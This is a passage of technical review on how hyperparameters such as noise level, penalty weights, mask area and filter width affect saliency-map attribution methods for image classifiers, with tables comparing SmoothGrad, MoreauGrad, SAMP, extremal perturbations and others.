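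Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, measured the effect on ImageNet pictures with a sparseness score on which higher means sparser. They also tested their own variant, AdaptGrad, which gives each pixel its own noise level:

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | AdaptGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.542 | 0.533 | 0.561 |
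| InceptionV3 | 0.555 | 0.542 | 0.562 |
| ResNet50 | 0.563 | 0.554 | 0.566 |

SmoothGrad made the plain gradient's maps slightly less sparse on all three networks. Zhou and colleagues also combined it with four other attribution methods. Across all five methods, SmoothGrad lowered sparseness in 11 of the 15 combinations of method and network. The exceptions include integrated gradients with a white baseline on InceptionV3, where sparseness rose from 0.708 to 0.756.

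SmoothGrad can still shift attribution onto the object. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, measured the share of positive attribution inside the object's outline. On a ResNet-50, it was 49% for the plain gradient and 57% for SmoothGrad. Attribution can shift this way without covering fewer pixels, which may be why smoothed maps look more minimal than they are.

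### Setting the noise level automatically

SmoothGrad's noise can push a pixel beyond black or white, to values that no image contains. With noise at 20% of the pixel range, about 12.6% of the noisy values fell outside that range. AdaptGrad therefore scales each pixel's noise to the pixel's distance from the nearer end of the range. At the recommended confidence level of 95%, the noise level is that distance divided by about 2.24, so a mid-grey pixel gets noise of about 22% of the range and a black pixel gets none.

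Most pixels receive less noise under AdaptGrad than under SmoothGrad, so AdaptGrad's higher sparseness is poor evidence that smoothing makes maps sparse. But its maps are slightly sparser than the plain gradient's, so some noise can increase measured sparseness if its level varies by pixel. The user no longer sets s but has to choose the confidence level, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge is still an empirical choice.

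Mehrpanah and colleagues choose one noise level per image. Taking the gradient amplifies high frequencies in the model's response and adding noise suppresses them, so together they let through a band of frequencies. For an ordinary SmoothGrad map, frequency k is weighted by k·exp(−k²s²/2), where s is the noise level. This weight is largest at k = 1/s, so a noise level of 0.15 emphasises frequencies around 7 and a level of 0.5 emphasises those around 2. Maps made with different noise levels can therefore contradict each other because they reflect different parts of the model's response. The method picks the level at which this band best matches the model's mix of frequencies. For Gaussian noise, this amounts to maximising s^(5/2) times the total of the squared-gradient map.

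The derivation has a problem because they apply it to squared gradients. Squaring removes the signs, as absolute values do, so the average squared slope of a pure ripple settles at half its peak however strong the noise is. Their formula wrongly implies that noise suppresses fast ripples in squared gradients too. The support for the rule therefore comes from their experiments, in which they report that it adapted well to Food101, a dataset of food photographs. They also propose averaging the maps over all noise levels from 0 to 1, which replaces the choice of a single level with a choice of weights. For simplicity, they weighted all levels equally.

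Murphy and Shrestha's method, Reveal-IG, starts from pure noise and gradually reveals the image, adding up the changes in the model's average output along the way. It stops while a small amount of noise remains. In one version, it stops at the largest noise level at which the average class score is still at least 95% of its value on the clean image. This criterion is sensible because it depends on how noise affects the model's score, but someone still has to choose the 95% threshold. The main experiments used a fixed noise level of 0.25 instead. Reveal-IG's clearest gains were in separating evidence for a class from evidence against it, and Murphy and Shrestha say its main advantage is not simply more concentrated maps.

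*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a method with its own smoothing parameter, τ. Combined with SmoothGrad, the method was on average about 67 times as stable as the next-best combination, but the user must then choose two smoothing strengths, and the best value of one may depend on the other.

### MoreauGrad: adding a term that produces zeros

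None of these rules for choosing the noise level sets any score to exactly zero. Zhang and Farnia (2023), in *MoreauGrad*, wanted maps that are both stable and sparse, and replaced the Gaussian averaging with an optimisation. For a class score g, they define a smoothed score called the Moreau envelope:

$$g^{\rho}(x)=\min_{\tilde x}\;\Big[g(\tilde x)+\frac{1}{2\rho}\lVert\tilde x-x\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

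Minimising the class score of x̃ plus a penalty for its distance from x gives a nearby image, x*, with a lower score. A larger ρ weakens the penalty, so x* can be further from x. The gradient of the envelope is (x − x*)/ρ, so the map is the difference between the two images, rescaled. As ρ approaches zero, the map becomes the plain gradient.

In the ReLU example, the score is already at its minimum at x = 0.5, so the best x̃ is x itself and the attribution is exactly 0 for every ρ. The envelope can therefore keep an attribution at zero where Gaussian noise would make it nonzero. It doesn't create zeros where the slope is small but nonzero, so Zhang and Farnia add an L1 term, η‖x̃ − x‖₁, to the minimisation to produce them.

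The squared distance is nearly free for tiny changes, so without the L1 term almost any slope is enough to move a pixel a little. The L1 term costs η per unit from the very start. A pixel moves only if the class score falls faster than that, and otherwise it keeps its value and gets a score of exactly 0. The operation behind this is soft-thresholding:

$$ST_{\alpha}(v)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } |v|\le\alpha\\ v-\operatorname{sign}(v)\,\alpha & \text{if } |v|>\alpha\end{cases}$$

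Suppose a linear model has slopes of 3, 0.4 and −1, and η is 0.5. The three scores become 2.5, 0 and −0.5, except that the definition reverses all the signs. Here the optimisation only sets gradients smaller than η in magnitude to zero and shrinks the others by η. On a real network it can do more, because all the pixels move together and the slopes change as they do, but η still acts as a cutoff on the slope. The zeros come from this cutoff, not from the smoothing, so the same operation would also give exact zeros on a plain gradient map.

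The smoothing provides stability. Zhang and Farnia assume that g is λ-weakly convex, which means that adding (λ/2)‖x‖² makes it convex. This limits how sharply the score can bend downwards. If ρ is between 0 and 1/λ, then for any small change δ to the image,

$$\lVert MG(x+\delta)-MG(x)\rVert_2\;\le\;\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\min\{\rho,\;1/\lambda-\rho\}}$$

The bound is tightest at ρ = 1/(2λ), where the map changes by at most 2λ times as much as the image. The same bound holds with the L1 term, for any η.

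The assumption fails for many ReLU networks. Flipping the example upside down gives −max(0, x − 1), whose kink bends downwards too abruptly for any λ to be large enough. With ρ = 1, the attribution then jumps from 0 to −1 as x increases past 0.5. To fix this, Zhang and Farnia first smooth the model with Gaussian noise. They show that noise of level s makes the model L/s-weakly convex if its output changes by at most L per unit of distance. This gives MoreauGrad a guarantee again, but adds SmoothGrad's noise level as a third setting.

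Zhang and Farnia tested MoreauGrad on CIFAR-10, tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. They made small changes to the images that were designed to alter the maps, then compared the maps before and after. MoreauGrad's maps changed less than those from SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and a SmoothGrad variant with its own sparsity step. The sparse version of MoreauGrad also produced plausible explanations of some of the network's mistakes. For example, when the network classified a gas pump as a tricycle, the map highlighted a person between two wheels.

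These tests are better evidence of stability than of minimality. They don't establish that the remaining pixels are a sufficient set. People also construct adversarial examples by lowering the class score while barely changing the image, so the map may show an efficient way to fool the classifier instead of the evidence it used.

The theorem did not determine the weights either. Zhang and Farnia tried values of ρ from 0 to 10, and the maps improved as ρ rose to 1 but could get worse beyond that. They then set ρ from the average size of the inputs, which gave 1, although the theorem's condition depends on the model. They tuned η by experiment, and the maps became sparser as it rose from 0 to 0.015.

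### Concentrating the scores by choosing a path

Changing the path that integrated gradients follows from the baseline to the image can concentrate the scores without a sparsity penalty or added noise. The scores add up to the total change in output on any path, including the straight one, so changing the path only redistributes that total.

For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), integrating gradients along the straight path gives each feature a score of 0.5. If the path changes x₁ first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ changes, so x₂ gets a score of 1 and x₁ gets 0. Changing x₂ first reverses the scores. These two attributions are sparser, but the zero score comes from the order in which the path changes the features, since the function treats both features alike and its output is 0 if either is 0.

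In *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) choose the path that maximises the variance of the scores. They reason that, since the total is fixed, high variance means the scores are concentrated on a few features. They prefer scores of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), with a variance of 0.069, to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), with a variance of 0.002. But scores can be negative, so large scores that cancel out can do better on this criterion than a truly sparse map. For example, the scores (5, −4, 0) also add up to 1 and have a variance of about 13.6.

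Searching every path is impossible, so the SAMP method builds one greedily. At each step, it selects the pixels with the largest product of gradient and remaining distance to their final values, then sets them to those values. An extended version, SAMP++, limits the size of each step and uses momentum, which averages the gradient with those of earlier steps.

They evaluated the results with two tests. Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first and records how quickly the output falls, so lower is better. Insertion adds them first, so higher is better. These are the averages over 100 ImageNet pictures:

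| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 0.605 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.197 | 0.725 |
| SAMP++ | 0.145 | 1.116 |
| SAMP with limited steps, both directions | 0.159 | 1.056 |
| The same, from image to baseline only | 0.108 | 0.659 |
| The same, from baseline to image only | 0.199 | 1.330 |

SAMP++ clearly beats the other methods, but the tests favour it because SAMP picks pixels for their effect on the output as it removes or adds them, which is close to what deletion and insertion measure. The last two rows show this effect, as a path that removes pixels does best on deletion and a path that adds them does best on insertion. Both tests also depend only on the order of the pixels, so they don't measure whether a few pixels hold most of the total attribution.

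SAMP has no penalty weight for size, but its user sets the number of pixels per step, the step limit, the momentum, the baseline and the direction. The choice of path is best seen as part of the attribution's definition. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) gives an example in which one method rated a feature up to six times as important as another, while a method with a different path remained relatively stable. It concludes that users have to interpret scores in light of the path.

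Even the step limit affects the result, and not only its numerical accuracy. Smaller steps should make the scores add up more accurately to the change in output, and in tests by Zhang and colleagues they did, up to a point. But the deletion score worsened from 0.159 to 0.279 as the limit shrank from 1/10 of the total distance to 1/200. At 1/50 it was 0.218, already worse than for ordinary integrated gradients.

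## How much do explanations change with their hyperparameters, and how can these be chosen?

Inventors of attribution methods usually choose values like SAMP's step limit by trial and error and publish one set of defaults, which later users copy. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) measured how the maps change when a user departs from those defaults.

Bansal and colleagues studied seven methods: plain gradients, input × gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME, meaningful perturbation and the sliding patch, which covers one square of the image at a time and records how far the class probability falls. They ran these on GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a robust version of each, produced by adversarial training, in which a network is trained on images altered to make it misclassify them. This training lowered accuracy on ImageNet's validation images from 69% to 51% for GoogLeNet and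 from 76% to 56% for ResNet-50, so they used 1,735 images that all four networks classified correctly.

### Changing one setting at a time

For each image, they made a reference map, usually with the published defaults, then changed one setting and compared the two maps using three measures of similarity. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and is 1 for identical maps. The third measure correlates the directions of edges in the two maps. These measures can disagree. For example, LIME gives one score to each superpixel, a small region of similar colour, so its maps keep the same outlines and remain similar on the edge measure even when the scores change.

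These are the average SSIM values:

| Setting changed | GoogLeNet | ResNet | Robust GoogLeNet | Robust ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad: 50 copies against 100 to 800 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| LIME: random seed | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Meaningful perturbation: random seed | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Sliding patch: 29 pixels against 5 to 53 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Sliding patch: 53 pixels against 52 and 54 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

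On the ordinary ResNet, changing only the random seed reduced the similarity of LIME's maps to 0.56. LIME hides random combinations of superpixels and fits a simple model to the results, and the seed determines which combinations it hides.

SmoothGrad's row seems inconsistent with Smilkov and colleagues' finding that maps changed little beyond 50 noisy copies. But they judged by eye, and SSIM also registers fine differences that a viewer would miss. A map's random error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies averaged, so a 50-copy map has about four times the error of an 800-copy map. Averaging more copies solves this problem, but it doesn't make the maps less sensitive to the noise level. When Bansal and colleagues changed the noise level from 0.2 to 0.1 or 0.3, the ordinary networks' maps also changed considerably.

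For meaningful perturbation, they compared the default blur radius of 10 with 5 and 30, and the default 300 steps with 10, 150 and 450. A larger blur radius made the ordinary ResNet's maps noisier and more scattered, but the robust ResNet's smoother and more localised. Which network appears to have the more compact evidence could therefore depend on the radius chosen.

On the ordinary ResNet, running the search for longer often didn't bring it closer to an answer, so the step count mattered more than it should. In one search on a picture of a studio couch, the mask looked stable at step 209, noisy at 289 and 319, stable again at 379 and 409, and noisy at 449. The default stopping point falls in the middle of this range. On the robust ResNet, the same search settled within about 10 steps.

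Fong and Vedaldi's original method always starts from a centred disc, so it has no seed to vary. When Bansal and colleagues replaced the disc with random starting masks, the results depended on the seed. They argue that the disc suits ImageNet because the object tends to be in the middle of its photographs. A fixed start makes the map reproducible only because the search follows the same path each time.

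The size of a sliding patch can directly determine the size of the explanation. Bansal and colleagues pasted a tennis ball onto a black image at two sizes. With the 84-pixel ball, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps, because covering so little of the ball hardly changed the output. With the 19-pixel ball, large patches marked an area bigger than the ball. A 53-pixel patch touches a 19-pixel ball from positions spanning 71 pixels, so the marked area can be nearly four times as wide as the ball. Choosing the right patch size therefore requires knowing the size of the evidence in advance.

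The table shouldn't be used to rank the methods, because the effect of four new seeds can't be directly compared with that of a 24-pixel change in patch size. A high SSIM also doesn't always indicate a useful explanation, since two blank maps would be identical.

### What averages hide

A map can change without becoming less accurate, so Bansal and colleagues also scored every map on localisation error, deletion and insertion. Meaningful perturbation with random starts on the ordinary ResNet had an average localisation error of 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across seeds for a single image. Deletion and insertion varied less, with standard deviations of about 0.05 around averages of 0.21 and 0.62. Changing the sliding patch by one pixel barely altered its maps, but the localisation error still had a standard deviation of 0.12.

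Bansal and colleagues warn that the average scores in most papers don't reflect this sensitivity. For seeds, this is because a new seed improves the map on some images and worsens it on others, so the changes mostly cancel. If the changes are independent across images, averaging over 1,735 images divides their standard deviation by about 42, from 0.056 to about 0.001 for the insertion score.

A setting that shifts the scores of most images in the same direction does change the average score. When Bansal and colleagues compared average insertion scores, changing the number of superpixels in LIME produced 130 times as much variation as changing the seed. In meaningful perturbation, the blur radius produced about 17 times as much variation as the seed and the number of steps 74 times as much, though the steps tested include a search stopped after only 10. So the warning holds for seeds but not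 for all settings. Someone who has to rely on one map for one patient still needs to know how much that map depends on the seed.

### When one model's map resembles another's

Smoothing can also make different models look alike. Bansal and colleagues compared SmoothGrad maps for the ordinary ResNet with plain gradient maps for the robust ResNet. As they increased the number of noisy copies from zero to 800, the average similarity rose by a factor of up to about 1.4. Guided backpropagation had a similar effect. The SSIM between its map for the ordinary ResNet and the robust ResNet's plain gradient averaged 0.377, compared with 0.239 when both maps were plain gradients. A user who sees only the cleaned-up maps might conclude that the ordinary ResNet is as robust as the robust one.

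The SmoothGrad result has another possible explanation. SmoothGrad's map is the gradient of a blurred version of the model, and blurring removes the rapid fluctuations that adversarial training also suppresses. The resemblance could therefore reflect a real similarity between the robust network and the blurred ordinary network. That would make the map no safer as a guide to the network actually in use. The experiment also doesn't establish how much of the resemblance comes from the models, since both maps may simply follow the edges in the photograph. A comparison with a plain edge detector would have helped to separate these explanations.

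### The settings that Bansal and colleagues left alone

These experiments vary meaningful perturbation's blur radius (a definitional hyperparameter) and its step count and seed (numerical ones), but not its size weight or TV weight. They show that a method with penalties can be sensitive to its hyperparameters, but not that the penalties cause the sensitivity. Changing LIME's seed or the sliding patch's width also had large effects. The sliding patch has no size penalty or smoothing term, so sensitivity to hyperparameters is clearly not limited to methods that aim for small explanations.

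*Soft Local Completeness*, published at the ICCV conference in 2025, does vary the penalty weights of its own method, SLOC. The method runs the model on 1,000 copies of an image, each with random patches hidden. It then fits a map in which the scores of the visible pixels should add up to roughly the model's output on each copy, with an L1 penalty and a TV penalty on the map. The table gives the range of the average insertion score minus the average deletion score, in percentage points, on a small vision transformer:

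| Setting | Values tried | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|
| L1 weight | 0 to 1 | 46.1 to 54.5 |
| TV weight | 0 to 1 | 52.6 to 56.8 |
| Patch size | 8 to 64 pixels | 50.0 to 53.1 |
| Optimisation steps | 25 to 1,000 | 47.3 to 54.9 |
| Probability that a patch stays visible | 0.1 to 0.9 | 27.3 to 54.0 |
| Number of masked copies | 10 to 2,000 | 22.5 to 54.3 |

The penalty weights matter less here than how the method samples its masks. The score stays between 53.3 and 54.5 for L1 weights from 0 to 0.1. Removing the TV penalty improves the score from 54.2 to 56.4.

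This can't be assumed to hold for meaningful perturbation, because the penalties in SLOC don't have to prevent adversarial masks. SLOC chooses the hidden patches at random and finishes running the model before it starts to fit the map, so the optimisation can't construct an image that fools the model. In a search that does feed its masks to the model, the TV weight can have a much larger effect, as it did on soundness in Gupta and colleagues' tests. However, both sets of results are averages over images, and neither measures how much an individual map changes when a weight is doubled.

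### Why a mask has no validation loss

Researchers can choose a classifier's regularisation strength by measuring its error on held-out labelled examples. This method doesn't work for a mask, because a mask explains one output for one image and isn't expected to apply to other cases. There is also no known correct mask to compare it with.

The search's own objective can't be used to choose λ, because its value depends on λ and totals for different weights aren't comparable. Choosing by the model's score alone would select the full strip in the six-pixel example. The closest equivalent to held-out data is a held-out baseline. A user can fit the mask with blur and then test it with noise or a flat colour, as Fong and Vedaldi did with their finished masks. This can expose a mask that works only with one particular baseline, but it can't determine how much smaller a mask must be to justify a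 given loss in the score.

Researchers in training-data attribution, which scores training examples instead of input features, have a better way to compare hyperparameter settings. They can retrain the model on subsets of the data and check how well the scores predicted the outcome. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025), raising one method's regularisation weight from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled its result on this kind of test. Most of the methods were sensitive to their settings, and the best values varied between datasets and models. Retraining takes a lot of compute, but it does indicate which of two settings is better.

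### Ablation paths

Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, look for a substitute in the score of the optimisation itself. Instead of one mask, they search for a sequence of masks that gradually replaces the whole image with the baseline. Write φₜ for the share of each pixel replaced at time t, so that φₜ is 1 minus the mask value used so far. An ablation path has to meet three conditions:

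- φ₀ is 0 everywhere and φ₁ is 1 everywhere, so the path starts at the image and ends at the baseline.
- The values never decrease, so a pixel can't come back after the path removes it.
- The average of φₜ over the image equals t, so the path removes area at a constant rate.

With x for the image and b for the baseline, the path's score is the model's average class probability along the way:

$$P(\varphi)=\int_0^1 f_c\big((1-\varphi_t)\,x+\varphi_t\,b\big)\,dt$$

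Suppose the probability is 1 until the class disappears and 0 afterwards. If fading the whole image evenly towards the baseline loses the class halfway, that path scores 0.5. A path that removes the background first and keeps the class until only 10% of the image remains scores 0.9. Maximising the score here means finding the smallest region that preserves the class, and no weight is needed to trade size against probability. This works only because the rate is constant. Otherwise, a path could stay at the full image for most of its length and score nearly 1.

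The search can still produce adversarial masks. Sagemüller and Verdier report that, without regularisation, it often reached nearly perfect scores. Along a path with such a score, the classifier keeps predicting the same class while almost all of the picture disappears. It is more likely that the search has fooled the classifier than that the evidence is tiny.

They therefore blur every mask in the path with a Gaussian filter after each optimisation step. The filter width replaces the TV weight as the smoothing hyperparameter, and it can be too large or too small. In one photograph of a dog, strong blurring moved the highlighted area into a corner of the image, with its peak in front of the dog's nose. They attribute this to a blob in a corner having most of its edge outside the image, where roughness is not penalised.

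To choose the filter's width, they looked at the scores of many paths together. They used 100 photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and a version of the method that optimises two paths at once. One path keeps the class for as long as possible and the other loses it as soon as possible, while an extra step pulls them together so that only the decisive features differ. With a narrow filter, a separate group of paths had suspiciously high scores, above 0.5 on this version's scale. This group disappeared once the filter was 5 pixels wide. Accuracy on the pointing game, which checks whether the map's highest point lies on the labelled object, was highest at 7 pixels.

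Sagemüller and Verdier suggest widening the filter until the suspicious group disappears. Their rule needs no labelled objects. The score also has no units tied to images, so the rule might work for other kinds of data that need a very different amount of smoothing.

The rule gives a lower limit, not an optimum, as the gap between 5 and 7 pixels shows. It also failed outright for another version of the method, which scores a single path together with its opposite. For that version, pointing accuracy fell steadily as the filter widened, because the blur pushed the highest point to the image border. The rule worked again after Sagemüller and Verdier suppressed the borders of every map, but this assumes that objects aren't near the edge, and the method can no longer locate those that are.

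A more basic difficulty is that both correct and adversarial explanations can score highly. Dabkowski and Gal's classifier needed only part of one seal's face to recognise seals, so a path that preserved just that part would correctly score very well. Widening the filter until such paths disappeared would remove correct explanations along with adversarial ones. The rule is safest where the real evidence is known to be fairly large.

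The other settings also still had to be chosen. On the same 100 photographs, switching off a step that pushes mask values towards 0 or 1 raised pointing accuracy from 40.6% to 46.2% in the single-path version with suppressed borders. An even simpler version had scored 83% on pictures of bees, but Sagemüller and Verdier couldn't find settings that kept it stable on larger, mixed datasets. On 1,000 COCO photographs, their best version reached 49.3%, against 57.1% for Grad-CAM.

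SLOC includes a different rule that needs no labels. For each image and patch size, it tries 13 probabilities of leaving a patch visible, with 50 masks each, and selects the one at which the model's output varies most. The reasoning is that a useful set of masks should include some that preserve the prediction and some that destroy it. On a ResNet, this rule gave an average insertion-minus-deletion score of 50.0, compared with 49.0 when one probability was chosen for all images using that score. With two patch sizes, the rule needs 1,300 masked copies of the image, more than the 1,000 used for the explanation itself. It works because the probability controls how informative the sampled images are, which can be measured from the model's outputs, but how much a reader should value a smaller map can't be measured that way.

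### Tests that have settings of their own

In practice, people tune explanation methods on the same tests they use to compare them. Localisation tests have few settings and can show that a map is far too diffuse or confined to a corner, but they need labelled objects, which most applications lack. Sagemüller and Verdier point out that a map may be most informative when it misses the object, because the classifier may be using the background. For example, Fong and Vedaldi's map for the "chocolate sauce" picture marks the spoon, and tuning for localisation would have favoured settings that leave the spoon out.

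Deletion and insertion metrics need no labels and test the model itself. They can show that a ranking of pixels fails to predict how the model responds when those pixels are removed. We can't use them to choose a baseline, because they already require one, or to decide how concentrated a map should be.

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, list four choices behind such a test: how many pixels to remove at each step, what to replace them with, how to turn the resulting curve into one number, and whether to normalise the attributions first. On 1,000 MNIST digits, changing only the replacement from random noise to blur changed which method won. Lower is better here, and LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) is a method that passes the output backwards through the network layer by layer:

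| Method | Replaced with noise | Replaced with blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Plain gradients | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

They then searched for settings that would favour a chosen method, using only values common in the literature. On a dataset of chest X-rays, they could make each of the three methods win, though sometimes by a small margin. On ImageNet, plain gradients stayed ahead whichever method they tried to favour. They also lowered individual methods' scores sharply, for example from 25.2 to 7.9 for LRP on MNIST, but much of this drop is probably a change of scale, because removing 56 pixels at a time gives a curve with half as many points as removing 28, and so a smaller area under it.

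SLOC's results show a similar reversal for the TV penalty. On insertion and deletion, which set removed pixels to zero, the method did better without it. Adding the penalty raised the score from 80.9 to 83.9 on a third test, which starts from a blurred image, sharpens the highest-scoring areas first and measures the model's accuracy against the amount of information revealed. Whether tuning would keep the penalty therefore depends on the test. So does the best number of optimisation steps, which was 75 for insertion and 1,000 for deletion. The published default of 500 is a compromise that also took into account how the maps looked to people.

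Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every plausible combination of test settings and averaging the ranks, which makes it much harder for a method to come first because of one lucky choice of settings. This takes more computation, someone still has to decide which settings are plausible, and the ranks depend on which methods are compared. The same procedure could compare several penalty weights for one method, though Wickstrøm and colleagues don't test this. It would find a weight that does well across many versions of the test, but that wouldn't show the weight is correct.

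It also matters whether the evaluation metric was used for tuning. *Soft Local Completeness* describes a rival method, Learning to Explain, that adjusts the map for each image while monitoring the metric of interest, and can keep the map that scores best. A good score then partly reflects how much the method optimised for that metric.

### Reporting the choices

If no test can determine the right settings, readers at least need to know which ones were used. In July 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, though it is not an agreed standard. The items include the exact output explained, the units scored, the baseline, the sampling design, the random seeds and the uncertainty of the result. Authors should also state whether they smoothed, clipped or thresholded the map before displaying it, which would reveal some of the ways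 that display choices can make an explanation look small.

One survey counts dependence on a baseline as a failure only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline, or presents the attribution as the single correct one. This is reasonable for hyperparameters that define what the attribution measures, as a baseline does, but less so for a penalty weight. Readers can understand "compared with a blurred image", but a total variation (TV) weight of 0.01 means little without the scale of every other term in the objective.

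None of the checklist's ten items covers penalty weights, perhaps because it is meant for methods that divide an output among features rather than for mask searches. For a mask, it would help to report the weights, the size of the result, the model's score on it, and how both change when each weight is halved or doubled. Readers could then see whether similar explanations appear across a wide range of weights or only within a narrow one, as in the six-pixel example.

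The checklist also has an item for a measure of faithfulness, but none explicitly for that measure's settings. One of its two worked examples includes an insertion score of 0.74 but not what the test replaced the missing pixels with, which makes the score hard to interpret given Wickstrøm and colleagues' results.

Published values can also be wrong. The implementation details of SLOC give an L1 weight of 0.1 and a TV weight of 0.01, but the scores reported for the full method match those in the rows for an L1 weight of 0.01 and a TV weight of 0.1, so the two values appear to have been swapped. Other values are not listed as settings. Sagemüller and Verdier mention a mask search from 2019 whose inventors emphasise that it avoids hyperparameters, but they count at least five fixed numbers in its examples.

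## Can a fixed size or threshold replace the penalty weight?

*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) introduced the mask search in which Sagemüller and Verdier counted five fixed numbers. Fong and Vedaldi had invented meaningful perturbation, but now objected to its penalty weights. The model's output and the mask's size and roughness have no common unit, so different weights give different masks, with no clear way to compare them. In the new method, the user sets the mask's size directly.

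### Fixing the area

For a chosen area a, as a fraction of the image, the search looks for

$$m_a=\operatorname*{argmax}_{m\in\mathcal M,\;\lVert m\rVert_1=a|\Omega|}\Phi(m\otimes x)$$

Here |Ω| is the number of pixels, Φ is the class score before the softmax, m ⊗ x is the image with everything outside the mask blurred, and 𝓜 is a set of smooth masks. To find a small explanation, the user repeats the search for several areas and takes the smallest one at which the score reaches a threshold Φ₀:

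$$a^*=\min\{a:\Phi(m_a\otimes x)\ge\Phi_0\}$$

Fong and colleagues call the mask at a* an extremal perturbation.

Gradient descent doesn't naturally keep the mask's area fixed, so the method sorts the mask's values from lowest to highest, compares them with a template of zeros followed by ones, and includes the squared differences in the loss. For a five-pixel mask with a target area of 40%, the template is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). The mask values 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0 sort to (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9), and the squared differences add up to 0.10. A mask with 0.4 everywhere has the same total area, but its squared differences add up to 1.20. An L1 penalty would be the same for both masks, whereas this loss favours masks that are nearly on/off as well as the right size.

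This area loss also has a weight. Fong and colleagues make it as large as they can without causing numerical problems, starting at 300 and doubling it twice during the search. Once the mask meets the target almost exactly, increasing the weight further should make little difference. The weight is therefore a numerical hyperparameter, unlike the λ in meaningful perturbation, which affects the mask's size.

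The mask is smooth because it is built from soft-edged discs. The search adjusts a coarse grid of values, and each value places one disc on the full-size mask. Where discs overlap, the mask takes the highest value (in practice, a smooth approximation of it). A cell set to 1 therefore stays at 1, whereas an ordinary blur would average a single bright cell with its dark neighbours and leave nothing close to 1. The mask also can't change faster from pixel to pixel than the edge of a disc does, so the objective needs no TV weight. However, the width of the disc sets a lower limit on the size of anything the mask can mark.

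The method does well on the pointing game, though it rarely comes first. These are the percentages of hits on two datasets of everyday photographs, VOC and COCO:

| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Plain gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
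| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

Grad-CAM, which has no size penalty or area to set, does better in three of the four columns. The pointing game only checks where a map peaks, so it doesn't establish that the masks are as small as they could be.

### The settings that remain

Fong and colleagues write that their innovations "remove all tunable hyper-parameters from the optimization problem". That is defensible for the first formula above, where the only free quantity is a. The complete procedure has many more:

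| Setting | Published value | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Areas tried | 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% | Definitional |
| Threshold Φ₀ | The score of the untouched image | Definitional |
| Baseline | Gaussian blur up to a maximum strength | Definitional |
| Disc width and spacing | Chosen in pixels | Definitional, since they limit which masks count |
| Sharpness of the smooth maximum | About 20 | Mostly numerical |
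| Area weight | 300, doubled twice | Numerical |
| Steps and momentum | 1,600 and 0.9 | Numerical |

So Sagemüller and Verdier's count is fair, though most users can leave the numerical settings alone. The mask areas are a bigger problem. For the pointing game, Fong and colleagues summed masks with areas of 2.5, 5, 10 and 20% on VOC, but used 1.8, 2.5, 5 and 10% on COCO because its objects are smaller. This adjustment requires knowing in advance how large the evidence is, and the sliding patch had the same problem.

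A fixed area can also prevent a mask from being minimal. The smallest default area, 5%, is about 2,500 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. If the model's evidence covers only 1% of the image, the mask must still cover 5%, so four-fifths of the mask will cover pixels outside that evidence.

The sweep over areas helps, but its guarantee is weaker than Fong and colleagues suggest. They say that no smaller mask scores as highly as the extremal one, which would make it the mask equivalent of a minimum set. This holds only among masks built from their discs, and only if the search found the best mask for every area, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee. With the six default areas, a result of 20% also leaves areas between 10% and 20% untested.

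### What a threshold leaves in

A threshold is easier to interpret than a penalty weight such as λ = 0.0001, because "the smallest set that scores at least 0.9" makes sense without knowing the scale of any other term. In the six-pixel example, however, this rule returns the artefact, because pixel 5 alone scores 0.92, while the object needs three pixels to reach 0.95. The rule returns the object only for thresholds above 0.92 and up to 0.95. Above 0.95, it returns the whole strip. A budget of one pixel also returns the artefact.

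A second rule, about shape, can exclude the artefact at pixel 5 by allowing at most one on/off change along the strip. Any threshold above 0.80 and up to 0.95 then gives the object. This is much easier to get right than the two penalty weights, where the correct smoothness weight depended on the size weight. As before, though, the rule would also exclude a real hairline fracture at pixel 5. In extremal perturbations, the discs constrain the shape. Smoothing is still needed when an area or a threshold replaces λ.

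Fong and colleagues' results hint at the problem. In a photograph of a porcupine, a mask of about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image. The background may have been counting against "porcupine", in which case hiding it would rightly raise the score. But the edge between the sharp and blurred areas may instead have added evidence of its own, and we can't tell which happened from the score alone.

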